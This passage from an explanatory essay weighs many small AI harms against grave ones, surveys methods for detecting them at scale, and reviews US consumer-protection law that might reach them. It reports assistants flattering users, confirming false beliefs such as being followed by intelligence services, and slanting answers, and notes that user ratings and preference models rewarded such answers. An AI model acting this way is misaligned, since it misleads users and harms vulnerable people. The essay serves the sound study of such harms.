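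Norcross also argues that most people already accept deaths for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, but few people think the government must impose one. Readers who decide that it must would have the same reason to support a limit of 40 or 30, or a ban on private cars.

Nobody can identify the people who die because of faster driving, but Norcross argues that this does not make their deaths less serious. In his example, two prisoners are awaiting execution, and a computer is about to choose at random which one to spare. An official unplugs the computer, and both prisoners die. There is no fact about which prisoner the official killed, yet the act is as bad as killing one person. If this is right, harm from an AI model is just as serious when nobody can tell which users it harmed.

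### The case against adding

The standard counterexample to the claim that many small harms can outweigh a great one comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, and Bertram (2006) quotes it in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand has been mashed, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour to run, and his injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

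This answer follows from contractualism, Scanlon's theory of morality, which holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, not on behalf of a group. Each viewer can therefore complain only of missing 15 minutes of football, and these complaints cannot be added together to outweigh Jones's, however many viewers there are.

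Bertram doubts that most people would agree with Scanlon about the match. A more serious problem is that the number of people harmed sometimes does seem to matter. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, notes that individualist theories deal well with a choice between a life and many headaches, but cannot easily explain why one should save several lives rather than one. Scanlon answers that an extra person's claim can break a tie between equal claims, but according to Zhang, critics remain unpersuaded. The tiebreaker is also little help when the harms are unequal but all grave, as in a choice between saving one person's life and saving a thousand people from paralysis.

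Larry Temkin challenges the third premise of the argument for adding. His argument, which Norcross credits originally to Stuart Rachels, concerns pain within one very long life. Any pain seems better than a slightly milder one that lasts several times as long. Repeating this comparison leads from two years of torture to a very long period of mild hangnail pain, in small steps that each make things worse. Yet hangnail pain of any duration seems better than the torture. If all these judgements are correct, "worse than" is not transitive, and the conclusion of the argument from death to headaches could be false even if every step is sound.

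Norcross replies that the judgements conflict. Suppose the life with torture is worse because it has some property, such as being miserable, that the life with a hangnail lacks. The sequence must then contain a first life without that property. That life should be better than the miserable one just before it, but Temkin's argument requires each life to be worse than the one before.

Giving up transitivity also makes some choices impossible to get right. If a death is worse than ten billion headaches, ten billion headaches are worse than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are worse than a death, then whichever of the three someone chooses, another would have been better. It seems more likely that people misjudge the hangnail case, since nobody can imagine thousands of years of mild pain.

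### Adding only the relevant harms

Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle that fits both judgements, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It works in three steps:

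1. Find the strongest claim to help on each side.
2. Set aside every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
3. Add up the remaining claims and help the side with the larger total.

The principle is the leading version of limited aggregation. The philosopher Hart explains that a claim is relevant if it is close enough in size to the claim it competes with. Football viewers' claims are irrelevant when they compete with Jones's, but could count against a claim of similar size, such as someone else's wish to watch a different programme. Voorhoeve's rationale is that a claim is irrelevant if its holder could not permissibly put it ahead of the other person's.

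The steps from death to headaches are also a problem for limited aggregation. Mutilations may be relevant to a death, and broken ankles to a mutilation, but broken ankles may be irrelevant to a death. Enough broken ankles would then outweigh a mutilation, and enough mutilations would outweigh a death, but no number of broken ankles could outweigh a death. The right choice would depend on which options were available.

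Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) objects that such views are inconsistent in other ways. Suppose a doctor can treat the people on only one of two islands. One has a million people with headaches, and the other has one person with a sprained ankle. On these views, if headaches are relevant to a sprain, the doctor should treat the headaches. But if each island also has one dying person, the two sides are equal, because neither headaches nor a sprain is relevant to a death. The million headaches no longer make any difference. It is odd that adding the same claim to both sides should change the answer. Mann's *The relevance view* defends limited aggregation against Tomlin's criticisms.

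Repetition causes another difficulty. Suppose that every day a government can either prevent one death or spare the same billion people a day-long headache, and it always prevents the death. After a year, it has saved 365 lives, and each of the billion people has had a headache all year in exchange for a reduction of about 1 in 2.7 million in their risk of dying. Almost anyone would refuse that exchange, even though each day's decision seemed right. This matters for AI because a fault in a model can recur every day the model is in use.

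Limited aggregation also needs a rule for whether to measure claims before or after the harm occurs. Each user of the second faulty assistant starts with only a one-in-a-million risk of death, which looks like a weak claim, but about 100 people end up dead. A regulator that counted only the initial risks might have to ignore those deaths to save one identified person from a broken leg. Counting only the outcomes would forbid a government from raising a speed limit for convenience if it expected even one extra death.

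### Harms nobody can notice

Some philosophers doubt that an effect can be a harm if the person affected could never notice it. Parfit shows that this view has an absurd consequence. Suppose 1,000 people can each add a pint of water to a supply shared equally among 1,000 thirsty, wounded men in the desert. Once 100 people have added theirs, each man will get a tenth of a pint. The 101st pint makes no noticeable difference, so on this view it relieves nobody's thirst. The same is true of every later pint, up to the thousandth. A whole pint would then relieve a man's thirst no better than a tenth of a pint. Parfit concludes that pain can become slightly better or worse without anyone noticing.

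Parfit was less sure about a lone torturer who adds one unnoticeable turn to pain that has natural causes. He was inclined to call this wrong, but knew many people who disagreed. He therefore preferred to explain why the thousand torturers act wrongly by what they do together. Nefsky objects in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that a torturer could answer, "my act makes no difference", and so deny being part of the group that causes the harm. Parfit gave up the group explanation in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*.

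Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) argues that individual acts matter in all cases where many people's acts together cause harm. In some of these cases, harm is triggered only when the number of acts reaches a threshold. If a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it has sold 25, a customer who knows nothing about its sales has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25. On average, each purchase therefore leads the shop to order one more chicken.

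In the torturers case, Kagan argues that the turns cannot all be unnoticeable. If the victim were asked "Are you in pain?" at every setting from 0 to 1,000, the answer would be "no" at the start and "yes" at the end. If every setting felt the same as the one before, the answer would never change. So at least one turn must make a noticeable difference, even if the only sign of it is that the victim hesitates before saying "no".

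Nefsky's 2011 reply, quoted in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), compares the victim to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. If someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time, the display eventually changes from 0 to 1. Some fluctuation in the machine or its surroundings probably determines when this happens, so the change does not show that the last increase made the difference. Similarly, a victim's answer could change at the 778th turn even though that turn did not make the pain worse.

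*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* responds that, for any given fluctuation, there must still be some lowest voltage at which the display would change. It also argues that pain comes in degrees, so each turn may make it slightly worse. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case. This supports Kagan's conclusion that there is always a threshold, but Gunnemyr points out that the threshold may be imperceptible. If only noticeable differences matter morally, Kagan has not shown that crossing it does harm. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, adds that even when an act has some chance of making a difference, that chance can be too small to matter in practice.

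This puzzle applies to a user who upvotes a flattering answer, since one rating among millions barely affects the next model. It applies much less to the developer, whose decision to release the model affects every user and may affect the same user hundreds of times. The effects of that decision add up more like those of a torturer in the Bad Old Days.

The puzzle also applies only to harms that consist of how something feels. Parfit notes that a dose of radiation can go unnoticed and still cause a fatal cancer years later. Likewise, a user may never notice that an assistant has made them overconfident, but that overconfidence can lead to a harm they do notice, such as the failure of their business.

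### Counting deaths from tiny doses of radiation

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, discusses unnoticed effects after the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the toxic gas leak at Bhopal, and agrees with Parfit that such effects matter. For radiation, the puzzle about unnoticed harm mostly disappears, because a small dose can count as a small chance of serious illness rather than a trivial harm.

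Regulators commonly assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the radiation dose, with no safe level. People get roughly 10 millionths of a sievert (the unit of dose) from natural sources in a day and a half. On this assumption, at a risk of about 5% per sievert, that dose would give a person a 1-in-2-million chance of a fatal cancer. If 100 million people received it, we would expect 50 deaths.

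The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice shapes radiation rules in most countries, recommended against this kind of calculation in 2007. Its reasons concern evidence, not whether small harms count morally. Researchers have measured the risk at much higher doses, and the proportional rule is a cautious assumption for setting limits. At very low doses the true risk could be lower or zero, so a figure of 50 deaths looks far more certain than it is. The ICRP still uses total doses to compare ways of protecting people.

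Critics reply that an assumption good enough for setting limits is also good enough for estimating deaths, and that leaving out small doses treats an uncertain risk as zero. Others reject the proportional assumption altogether because they doubt that very low doses cause cancer. A compromise is to publish the estimate with a range that includes zero and show how much of the total comes from the smallest doses.

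The same caution applies to estimates of harm from AI. If researchers measured extra crises among people who use a chatbot for hours a day and then assumed a proportional risk for people who use it for minutes, most of their estimated total could come from that assumption. If they instead measured the rate across all users, the ICRP's objection would be much weaker.

### Flattery, persuasion and factual errors

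The table shows whether each kind of harm could outweigh a single death if it affected enough people, assuming that people's claims depend on what eventually happens to them, not on their risk beforehand.

| Harm | Adding all harms (Norcross) | Comparing individuals (Scanlon) | Adding relevant harms (Voorhoeve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery makes users slightly too proud of their work | Yes | No | No |
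| Flattery causes severe mental-health crises | Yes | Only if a crisis is as grave as a death | Yes, if a crisis is relevant to a death |
| A political slant shifts opinions but changes no result | Yes | No | No |
| A political slant decides an election, and the winner's policies cost several lives | Yes | Yes, by the tiebreaker | Yes |
| A factual error costs each user $20 | Yes | No | No |
| A factual error about a medicine kills several users | Yes | Yes, by the tiebreaker | Yes |

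The answers differ most for flattery, because most of its effects are mild. They differ less for medical errors, where the main concern is a small risk of death rather than a trivial loss.

Persuasion is harder to classify because its most serious effects depend on a threshold. A slant that shifts 100,000 votes may leave an election result unchanged or decide who governs. Parfit's discussion of voting suggests multiplying the chance of changing the result by the harm it would do to everyone, so even an unlikely change could matter a great deal. Contractualism also allows people to object to how they are treated, not only to the effect on their well-being. A voter misled by an assistant could therefore have a complaint even if the result stayed the same, though it would be much weaker than a dying person's.

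The views usually agree when preventing the small harms doesn't mean allowing a grave one. If removing flattery would deprive users only of some pleasant compliments, someone who would otherwise lose a month's work on a hopeless plan has the stronger claim, even without adding up losses across people. The choice is harder for a regulator with enough staff to prevent a few deaths or to spare millions of people a small loss, but not both.

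Enough property damage in a single incident can meet SB 53's threshold even if nobody is hurt, so the law already reflects a position on part of this question.

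## Detecting harm when each case looks ordinary

Regulators and developers have to find small harms before they can compare them with large ones. In the earlier example of 5,000 extra mental-health crises a month, each extra crisis looks like the 100,000 that would have happened anyway, so detecting the increase requires comparing rates instead of studying individual cases. Researchers can classify conversations, pool users' complaints, give different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups, or look for changes in public statistics such as hospital records.

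### Classifying conversations

The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues shows how a company can search for faults that nobody has complained about. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small, inexpensive model discarded those with little bearing on the user's beliefs or decisions, such as purely technical tasks, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential for distortion from "none" to "severe".

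About 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the sample, had severe potential to distort users' beliefs. In some, Claude told users over dozens of exchanges that coincidences proved relatives or intelligence services were following them. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, the most common problem was that Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and it rarely invented facts. The beliefs most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling.

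The researchers also found signs that users had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of the sample. Some users had ended relationships or sent angry messages because of these beliefs. This group includes conversations with only moderate potential, so it is not simply a part of the 0.076%. Another 0.018% of the sample showed signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

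An average over all conversations hides large differences between subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software. Software accounted for about 40% of use, so growth in its share could lower the overall rate without making Claude safer for people asking about relationships.

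Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Users raised risky subjects more often, but the share also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although the share rose gradually over several months. People may also have become more willing to confide in an AI. The mix of people leaving ratings may have changed too. If models failed at fewer tasks, fewer users would have complained about failures, and personal conversations would have made up more of the rated ones. The researchers could not tell which of these explanations applied.

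User ratings would not have exposed the problem. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief received more approval than average, while those in which users regretted their actions received much less. Users can report only the harms they notice, and people who hold a false belief think it is true.

The preference model that Anthropic uses in training was not a reliable filter either. The researchers had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited distortion. Choosing the answers the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of distorting answers.

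Classification can miss harms too. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user whose beliefs shifted over months. A slight political slant would also be hard to find this way, because each answer may be defensible and the slant may appear only in the average of thousands of answers.

A company also has to decide what to look for. When some ChatGPT users began to lose touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They were not yet searching for signs of distress, so the company did not know how common those signs were in conversations.

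OpenAI's alignment blog describes a broader search in which AI judges review millions of conversations for anything that seems to have gone wrong for the user. Users appeared unable to notice some of the faults the judges found. But, like other AI graders, these judges may make the same mistakes as the assistant.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

OpenAI published its first estimates of distress among ChatGPT users in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. The table gives these estimates, with head counts based on the 800 million weekly users that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reported that month.

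| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also includes suicidal thoughts and indirect signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One user can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. Later accounts have also confused the categories. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, although OpenAI counted them separately. Gomez and colleagues tested escalation rules using a figure of 500,000 users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and that figure seems to contain the same error.

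These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some of them would have been in crisis anyway.

OpenAI has since published more about how ChatGPT responds to distressed users than about how many there are. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new total of 900 million weekly users and describes tests with long simulated conversations, but contains no new estimate of how many users are distressed. *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* reports that safe responses by a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Any new estimates of distress may not reveal a trend because, as OpenAI warned in 2025, changes in its methods could make later figures impossible to compare with earlier ones.

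### Why most alarms can be false

Rare faults are hard to count because a classifier can misjudge the many harmless conversations as well as the few harmful ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag.

Suppose 0.076% of conversations are harmful, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of a million conversations, 760 are harmful, and the classifier flags 684 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,240 harmless ones, or about 9,992. Only about 6% of its 10,676 flags are correct.

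A company that published the share of flagged conversations would report a rate of 1.07%, about 14 times the true one. If it knows how accurate the classifier is, it can correct the figure with a standard formula from medical screening:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives

(0.010676 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.00076

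which is the 0.076% the example started with.

The correction works only if the company knows the specificity very precisely. The formula would give a rate of 0.13% if the company believed the specificity was 99.05%, but 0.02% if it believed 98.95%. Reviewers would have to check about 150,000 harmless conversations to measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points.

Checking a random sample of the flags takes much less work. If reviewers read 1,000 of them and found 64 were correct, the company could estimate the true rate at 0.076%, give or take 0.018 percentage points. This still assumes the company knows how many harmful conversations the classifier misses. Finding those is slow because only about one in 13,000 unflagged conversations is harmful.

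The classifier in the example is less specific than the process Sharma and colleagues used, which rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe for distortion of beliefs. Even if all of those ratings were wrong, the specificity would be at least 99.92%. But at such low rates, small differences in specificity still matter to the estimate. With a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate would be about 0.07% if the specificity was 99.99%, but only about 0.03% if it was 99.95%.

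The checks by Sharma and colleagues were too small to show which is closer. A person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model's ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. They had deliberately included many apparently severe conversations, so the test does not show how often the model would flag harmless ones in ordinary use. In a separate check, the smaller model used for initial screening discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

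Human judgement is not a perfect standard either. In OpenAI's tests, clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether an answer to a distressed user was acceptable. OpenAI also says it has to tolerate some false alarms to avoid missing too many people in danger. That is sensible when a flag leads to a gentler answer or a helpline number, but anyone using the flags to count harm needs to correct for the false alarms.

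### Pooling users' reports

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that users' posts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update served as an informal reporting system. But that fault was unusually easy to publicise because it affected people everywhere and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A fault that affects few users, or makes a dull post, may never attract attention. The paper proposes permanent systems that would collect and combine reports about a particular AI product and lead to action. It found no public system of this kind in mainstream use.

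Such a system needs a rule for deciding when reports amount to evidence. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone exposed. If women over 65 make up 10% of a drug's users but 20% of those reporting a side effect, they are overrepresented by a factor of 2. The system raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that a group's factor exceeds a chosen value, β.

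Reports arrive one at a time, and running an ordinary statistical test after each one would eventually produce a false alarm by chance. One version of the method limits this risk by treating the test as a series of bets. For each group, the tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that each new report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group were overrepresented by a factor of exactly β. If the true factor is β or less, the money should not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $10 is at most 1 in 10.

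Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 1.5. The odds are fair if 15% of reports come from the group. At a moderate stake, the money grows by 42.5% with each report from the group and shrinks by 7.5% with each report from anyone else. If the group sends in 30% of the reports, the money takes about 110 reports to reach $290, the threshold for testing 29 groups at once while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%. The actual method also adjusts the stake as reports come in.

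Overrepresentation does not prove that a group suffers more harm, because some groups may complain more readily. Let b be the most by which a group's number of reports per case of harm could exceed the average. The group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is then at least

β / b

If a group is overrepresented by a factor of at least 1.75 and reports at most 1.25 times as readily as average, its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, meaning it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. But if it could report 1.75 times as readily, the bound falls to 1, and the reports no longer show that the group suffers extra harm. The limit on how much more readily the group reports, b, can't be determined from reports alone, so it has to be estimated from other evidence or assumed.

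Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18–29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12–17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which side effect to look for. In early 2021, a doctor would first have had to suspect a heart problem.

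For mortgages, the researchers had no reports to test, so they simulated them. They used data on about 183,000 applicants rejected by three large American lenders in 2019, and divided the applicants into 115 groups by age, race and sex. They counted a rejection as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The table shows the average number of reports the betting test needed before its first alarm, and the true relative risk of the group it flagged.

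| Applicants most likely to report | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All equally likely | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Those with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Even when most reports came from people whom the lender had good reason to refuse, the betting test found groups that really were worse off. With β at 1.6 and the same unhelpful reports, a quicker but less rigorous test raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had a relative risk of only 1.05.

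The method finds groups that suffer more harm than others, so it misses harm that falls evenly. If an assistant gives every user the same bad tax advice, each group's share of the reports will match its share of users, even if the number of complaints doubles. A developer could get around this by treating the users of each model version as a group. If the new version's users are half of all users but send two-thirds of the complaints, they are overrepresented by a factor of 1.33. This works only while both versions are in use and similar people use each.

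Pooling reports also cannot reveal harm that users do not notice. A man who has chest pain after a vaccination can report it, but someone who is overconfident about a business plan does not know that anything is wrong.

### Comparing versions at random

A randomised trial can detect harm even when users don't notice it. A company randomly assigns people to the old or new version of a model, then compares how often each group has a bad outcome. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike. Sharma and colleagues list such trials among the research still needed.

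The difficulty is size. In the crisis example, 1 in 1,000 users has a crisis in a given month without the model, and the model raises that rate by 5%. Suppose a trial compares a version with this fault to one without it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the trial) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then

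n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.00105. The figure of 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 6.4 million people per group. One group would have about 6,400 crises and the other 6,720. The difference of 320 is just under three times the typical random variation of about 115.

| Outcome | Increase in rate | People needed per group |
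|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 6.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 64 million |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 7,700 |

The last row matches the earlier case in which all the extra crises fall on a vulnerable 1% of users. A far smaller trial is enough if researchers can identify those people in advance. Otherwise, they would need a trial of ordinary users as large as before.

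No university could recruit 13 million people, but a company with a billion users could include that many in a single release. Companies often try an update on a small share of users first, and if nearly everyone else stays on the old version, the new one needs about 3.3 million users instead of 6.4 million. A much smaller study is easy to dismiss. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, researchers who had studied heavy users suggested that ChatGPT prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the company adopted the idea only months later.

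These calculations assume that researchers know who had a crisis, but a company usually sees only the conversations. A user who goes to hospital may never mention it, and one who stops using the assistant may have recovered, switched to another assistant or died. Counting signs of distress in conversations is a poor substitute, because a warmer model might encourage people to talk about problems they would otherwise have hidden. Recorded distress could then rise even if nobody felt worse.

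False alarms would also make the difference harder to detect. If researchers counted crises with the classifier from the earlier example, they would need about 86 million people per group, because most flags in both groups would be wrong. They could instead survey a random sample, or ask people for permission to check their medical records, though the people who agree may not be typical.

Many companies test product changes without asking each user. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University revealed that they had altered the news feeds of about 689,000 people to see whether their moods would change, and critics objected that nobody had given informed consent. Consent is a more serious problem in a trial that looks for mental-health crises. It would be wrong to give people a version of a product that the company already believes is harmful just to measure the damage.

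A trial is easier to justify when the company does not know which version is safer and would otherwise release the new one to everybody. Keeping some users on the old version then exposes fewer people to a possible fault and makes the fault easier to detect. The company could tell users that it runs these comparisons, let them opt out, exclude people in obvious danger and stop early if one group does worse. But some users would leave, and those who opted out would have to be given a known version, not just left out of the statistics.

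A very large trial can still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o versions tracked whether users liked the new one, which they did. A month-long trial would miss harm that takes a year to build up, and companies may replace both versions before the year is over. Randomising individuals also misses some effects on other people, such as a user's sister who never gets an apology. Researchers could measure those effects by giving different versions to different towns.

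### Looking for harm in population data

Health records cover outcomes that nobody mentions to a chatbot, including harm to people who never use one. Researchers can compare emergency admissions before and after a new model's release with the number they would expect from earlier years.

Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 50,000 have a crisis in a normal month. If 30% of adults use a model that raises their crisis rate by 5%, the national total rises by 750, or 1.5%. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 224, so an increase of 750 should stand out.

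But national totals also change for other reasons. Exams, a rise in unemployment or a new way of recording admissions could easily add 1.5%. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when something else that affects the outcome changes along with the exposure. A fault that a company fixes quickly is even harder to find. A fault lasting four days, roughly as long as the GPT-4o one, would add about 100 crises to the month.

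When a company releases a model in one country before another, researchers can use the second country as a comparison group and check whether admissions change only in the first. Service interruptions also allow comparisons. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the data-protection authority intervened, so researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours during that time. But few people used chatbots then, and some Italians could still reach ChatGPT through foreign servers. Today, a global company may update its model for everyone within two days, which leaves no unaffected country for comparison.

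Researchers could better identify the cause by linking individual health records to records of AI use, with permission. They could then compare the same person's health in months of heavy and light use, which controls for differences between people that stay constant, such as childhood or family history. This comparison would not rule out the possibility that people use a chatbot more because they are already distressed.

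Health records also contain nothing about false beliefs, lost money or changed votes. Tax records, insolvency figures and opinion polls cover some of these outcomes, but they have the same problem with confounding. Population data are therefore most useful for checking suspicions raised by conversations, complaints or a trial. They can also set an upper limit on the harm. If researchers would have detected a 5% rise in national admissions but found none, the model probably did not cause a rise that large, unless something else reduced admissions at the same time.

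### Who holds the data

To measure harm directly, someone would have to combine two kinds of records. AI companies have records of what their models told people, which version each person used and when it changed. Hospitals, banks and tax offices have records of what happened to those people afterwards.

AI companies delete some of the evidence before anyone looks for it. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in conversations that users had rated. Deletion protects users from leaks and misuse, but it also prevents researchers from finding out later when a fault began. Companies could delete the conversations but keep monthly counts for each model version. They would then have to choose in advance what to count, and could not apply a better classifier to old conversations.

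Privacy also limits how well anyone can check a classifier. For the main sample, Sharma and colleagues relied on automated ratings and summaries of groups of similar conversations. Nobody read the originals, which protected users but meant that no person could check the flagged conversations.

OpenAI reportedly has hundreds of contractors review ChatGPT conversations, some of which contain personal information, according to Ferreira (2026), *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. People who know that a stranger may read their messages could stop confiding in the assistant, and the company would then record less distress without having reduced it. Human review is also limited by scale. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a tiny team searching millions of ChatGPT messages cannot keep up with the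 disturbing ones.

Outsiders without access to private conversations can still question a public model while posing as users, collect complaints, and study conversations that volunteers donate. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own assistant. But outsiders cannot confirm that 0.076% of Claude conversations or 0.15% of ChatGPT users belong in a given category, because only Anthropic and OpenAI can draw random samples of them.

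An auditor could still test the classifier behind those figures by writing conversations with known faults, mixing them with harmless ones and having the company run it on them. The auditor could then estimate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity without seeing any user's messages, although invented conversations may be easier to classify than real ones. To check the rate itself, the auditor would need to work inside the company, choose a random sample of real conversations and publish only the totals.

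## Existing laws that reach small harms to many people

A regulator that detects a diffuse harm needs the legal power to act on it. SB 53 doesn't provide that power because it covers only a few kinds of single incident, but several older, broader laws might. Consumer protection law is the most promising because it already lets regulators add up small losses.

### The FTC's test for unfair practices

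The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1980) explained that a practice is unfair if it causes an injury that meets three tests:

1. the injury is substantial;
2. it outweighs any benefits of the practice to consumers or competition;
3. consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

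Congress added these tests to the FTC Act in 1994. According to a footnote in the 1980 statement, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". Orkin, a pest-control company, raised the annual fees on about 207,000 contracts that had promised fixed prices. Customers lost an average of about $34 each, for a total of more than $7 million. In 1988 a federal appeals court agreed that the injury was substantial.

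An AI assistant that misread a tax rule and cost a million people $20 each would probably pass the first test too. Flattery is a harder case, because the FTC does not pursue trivial or speculative harms, and emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The agency would need evidence that flattery had cost people money or endangered their health. A slight shift in political opinions would very probably fail the test.

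The result of the second test depends on what counts as the practice. In a 2014 case, the FTC objected that Apple did not tell parents that entering a password for one purchase in an app let children buy more for 15 minutes. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. One commissioner dissented, arguing that the harm was small compared with the benefits of Apple's design. The majority considered only the benefits of failing to tell parents, not those of the whole product. On the majority's approach, a developer defending its assistant's flattery could count only the benefits of the flattery itself, such as the pleasure people take in it, and not the hours the assistant saves them.

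Hidden faults fit the third test well, because users cannot avoid flattery or errors they do not notice. The 1980 statement criticises sellers who "withhold or fail to generate critical price or performance data". That description might apply to a developer that never measured how often its assistant misleads people. The developer could reply that it warns users about mistakes and that they can check important answers elsewhere.

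The FTC has limited power to act on the harms its definition covers. It can usually order a first-time offender to stop, but it can seek fines only if the company breaks that order or a more specific rule. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended a method the agency had often used to recover consumers' money. By its own account, the FTC also almost entirely avoided the unfairness test in the 1990s, after overreaching in the 1970s by using it to enforce its view of public policy.

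### Government action on chatbots in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. A year later it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of CBS and ABC reports, says neither broadcaster identified the conduct being investigated.

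The FTC has also warned, in a proposed policy, that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with certain state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A developer that changed its assistant to comply with such a law could then face a claim from the FTC.

Many state consumer protection laws allow penalties for each violation. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) focuses on suicides and shootings, but it also covers flattery, factual errors and a decline in users' critical thinking. It applies the same three tests as the FTC and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation that OpenAI knew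 or should have known was unfair or deceptive.

Florida's evidence for the diffuse harms in its complaint is uneven. The complaint cites the EBU and BBC study as showing that about 45% of answers about world events contain errors, but that figure also counts problems such as poor sourcing. Florida relies heavily on a study in which 54 people wrote essays to support its claim of cognitive decline. The complaint also calls sycophancy a deliberate feature, whereas OpenAI has described the flattery in its April 2025 update as an unintended result of training.

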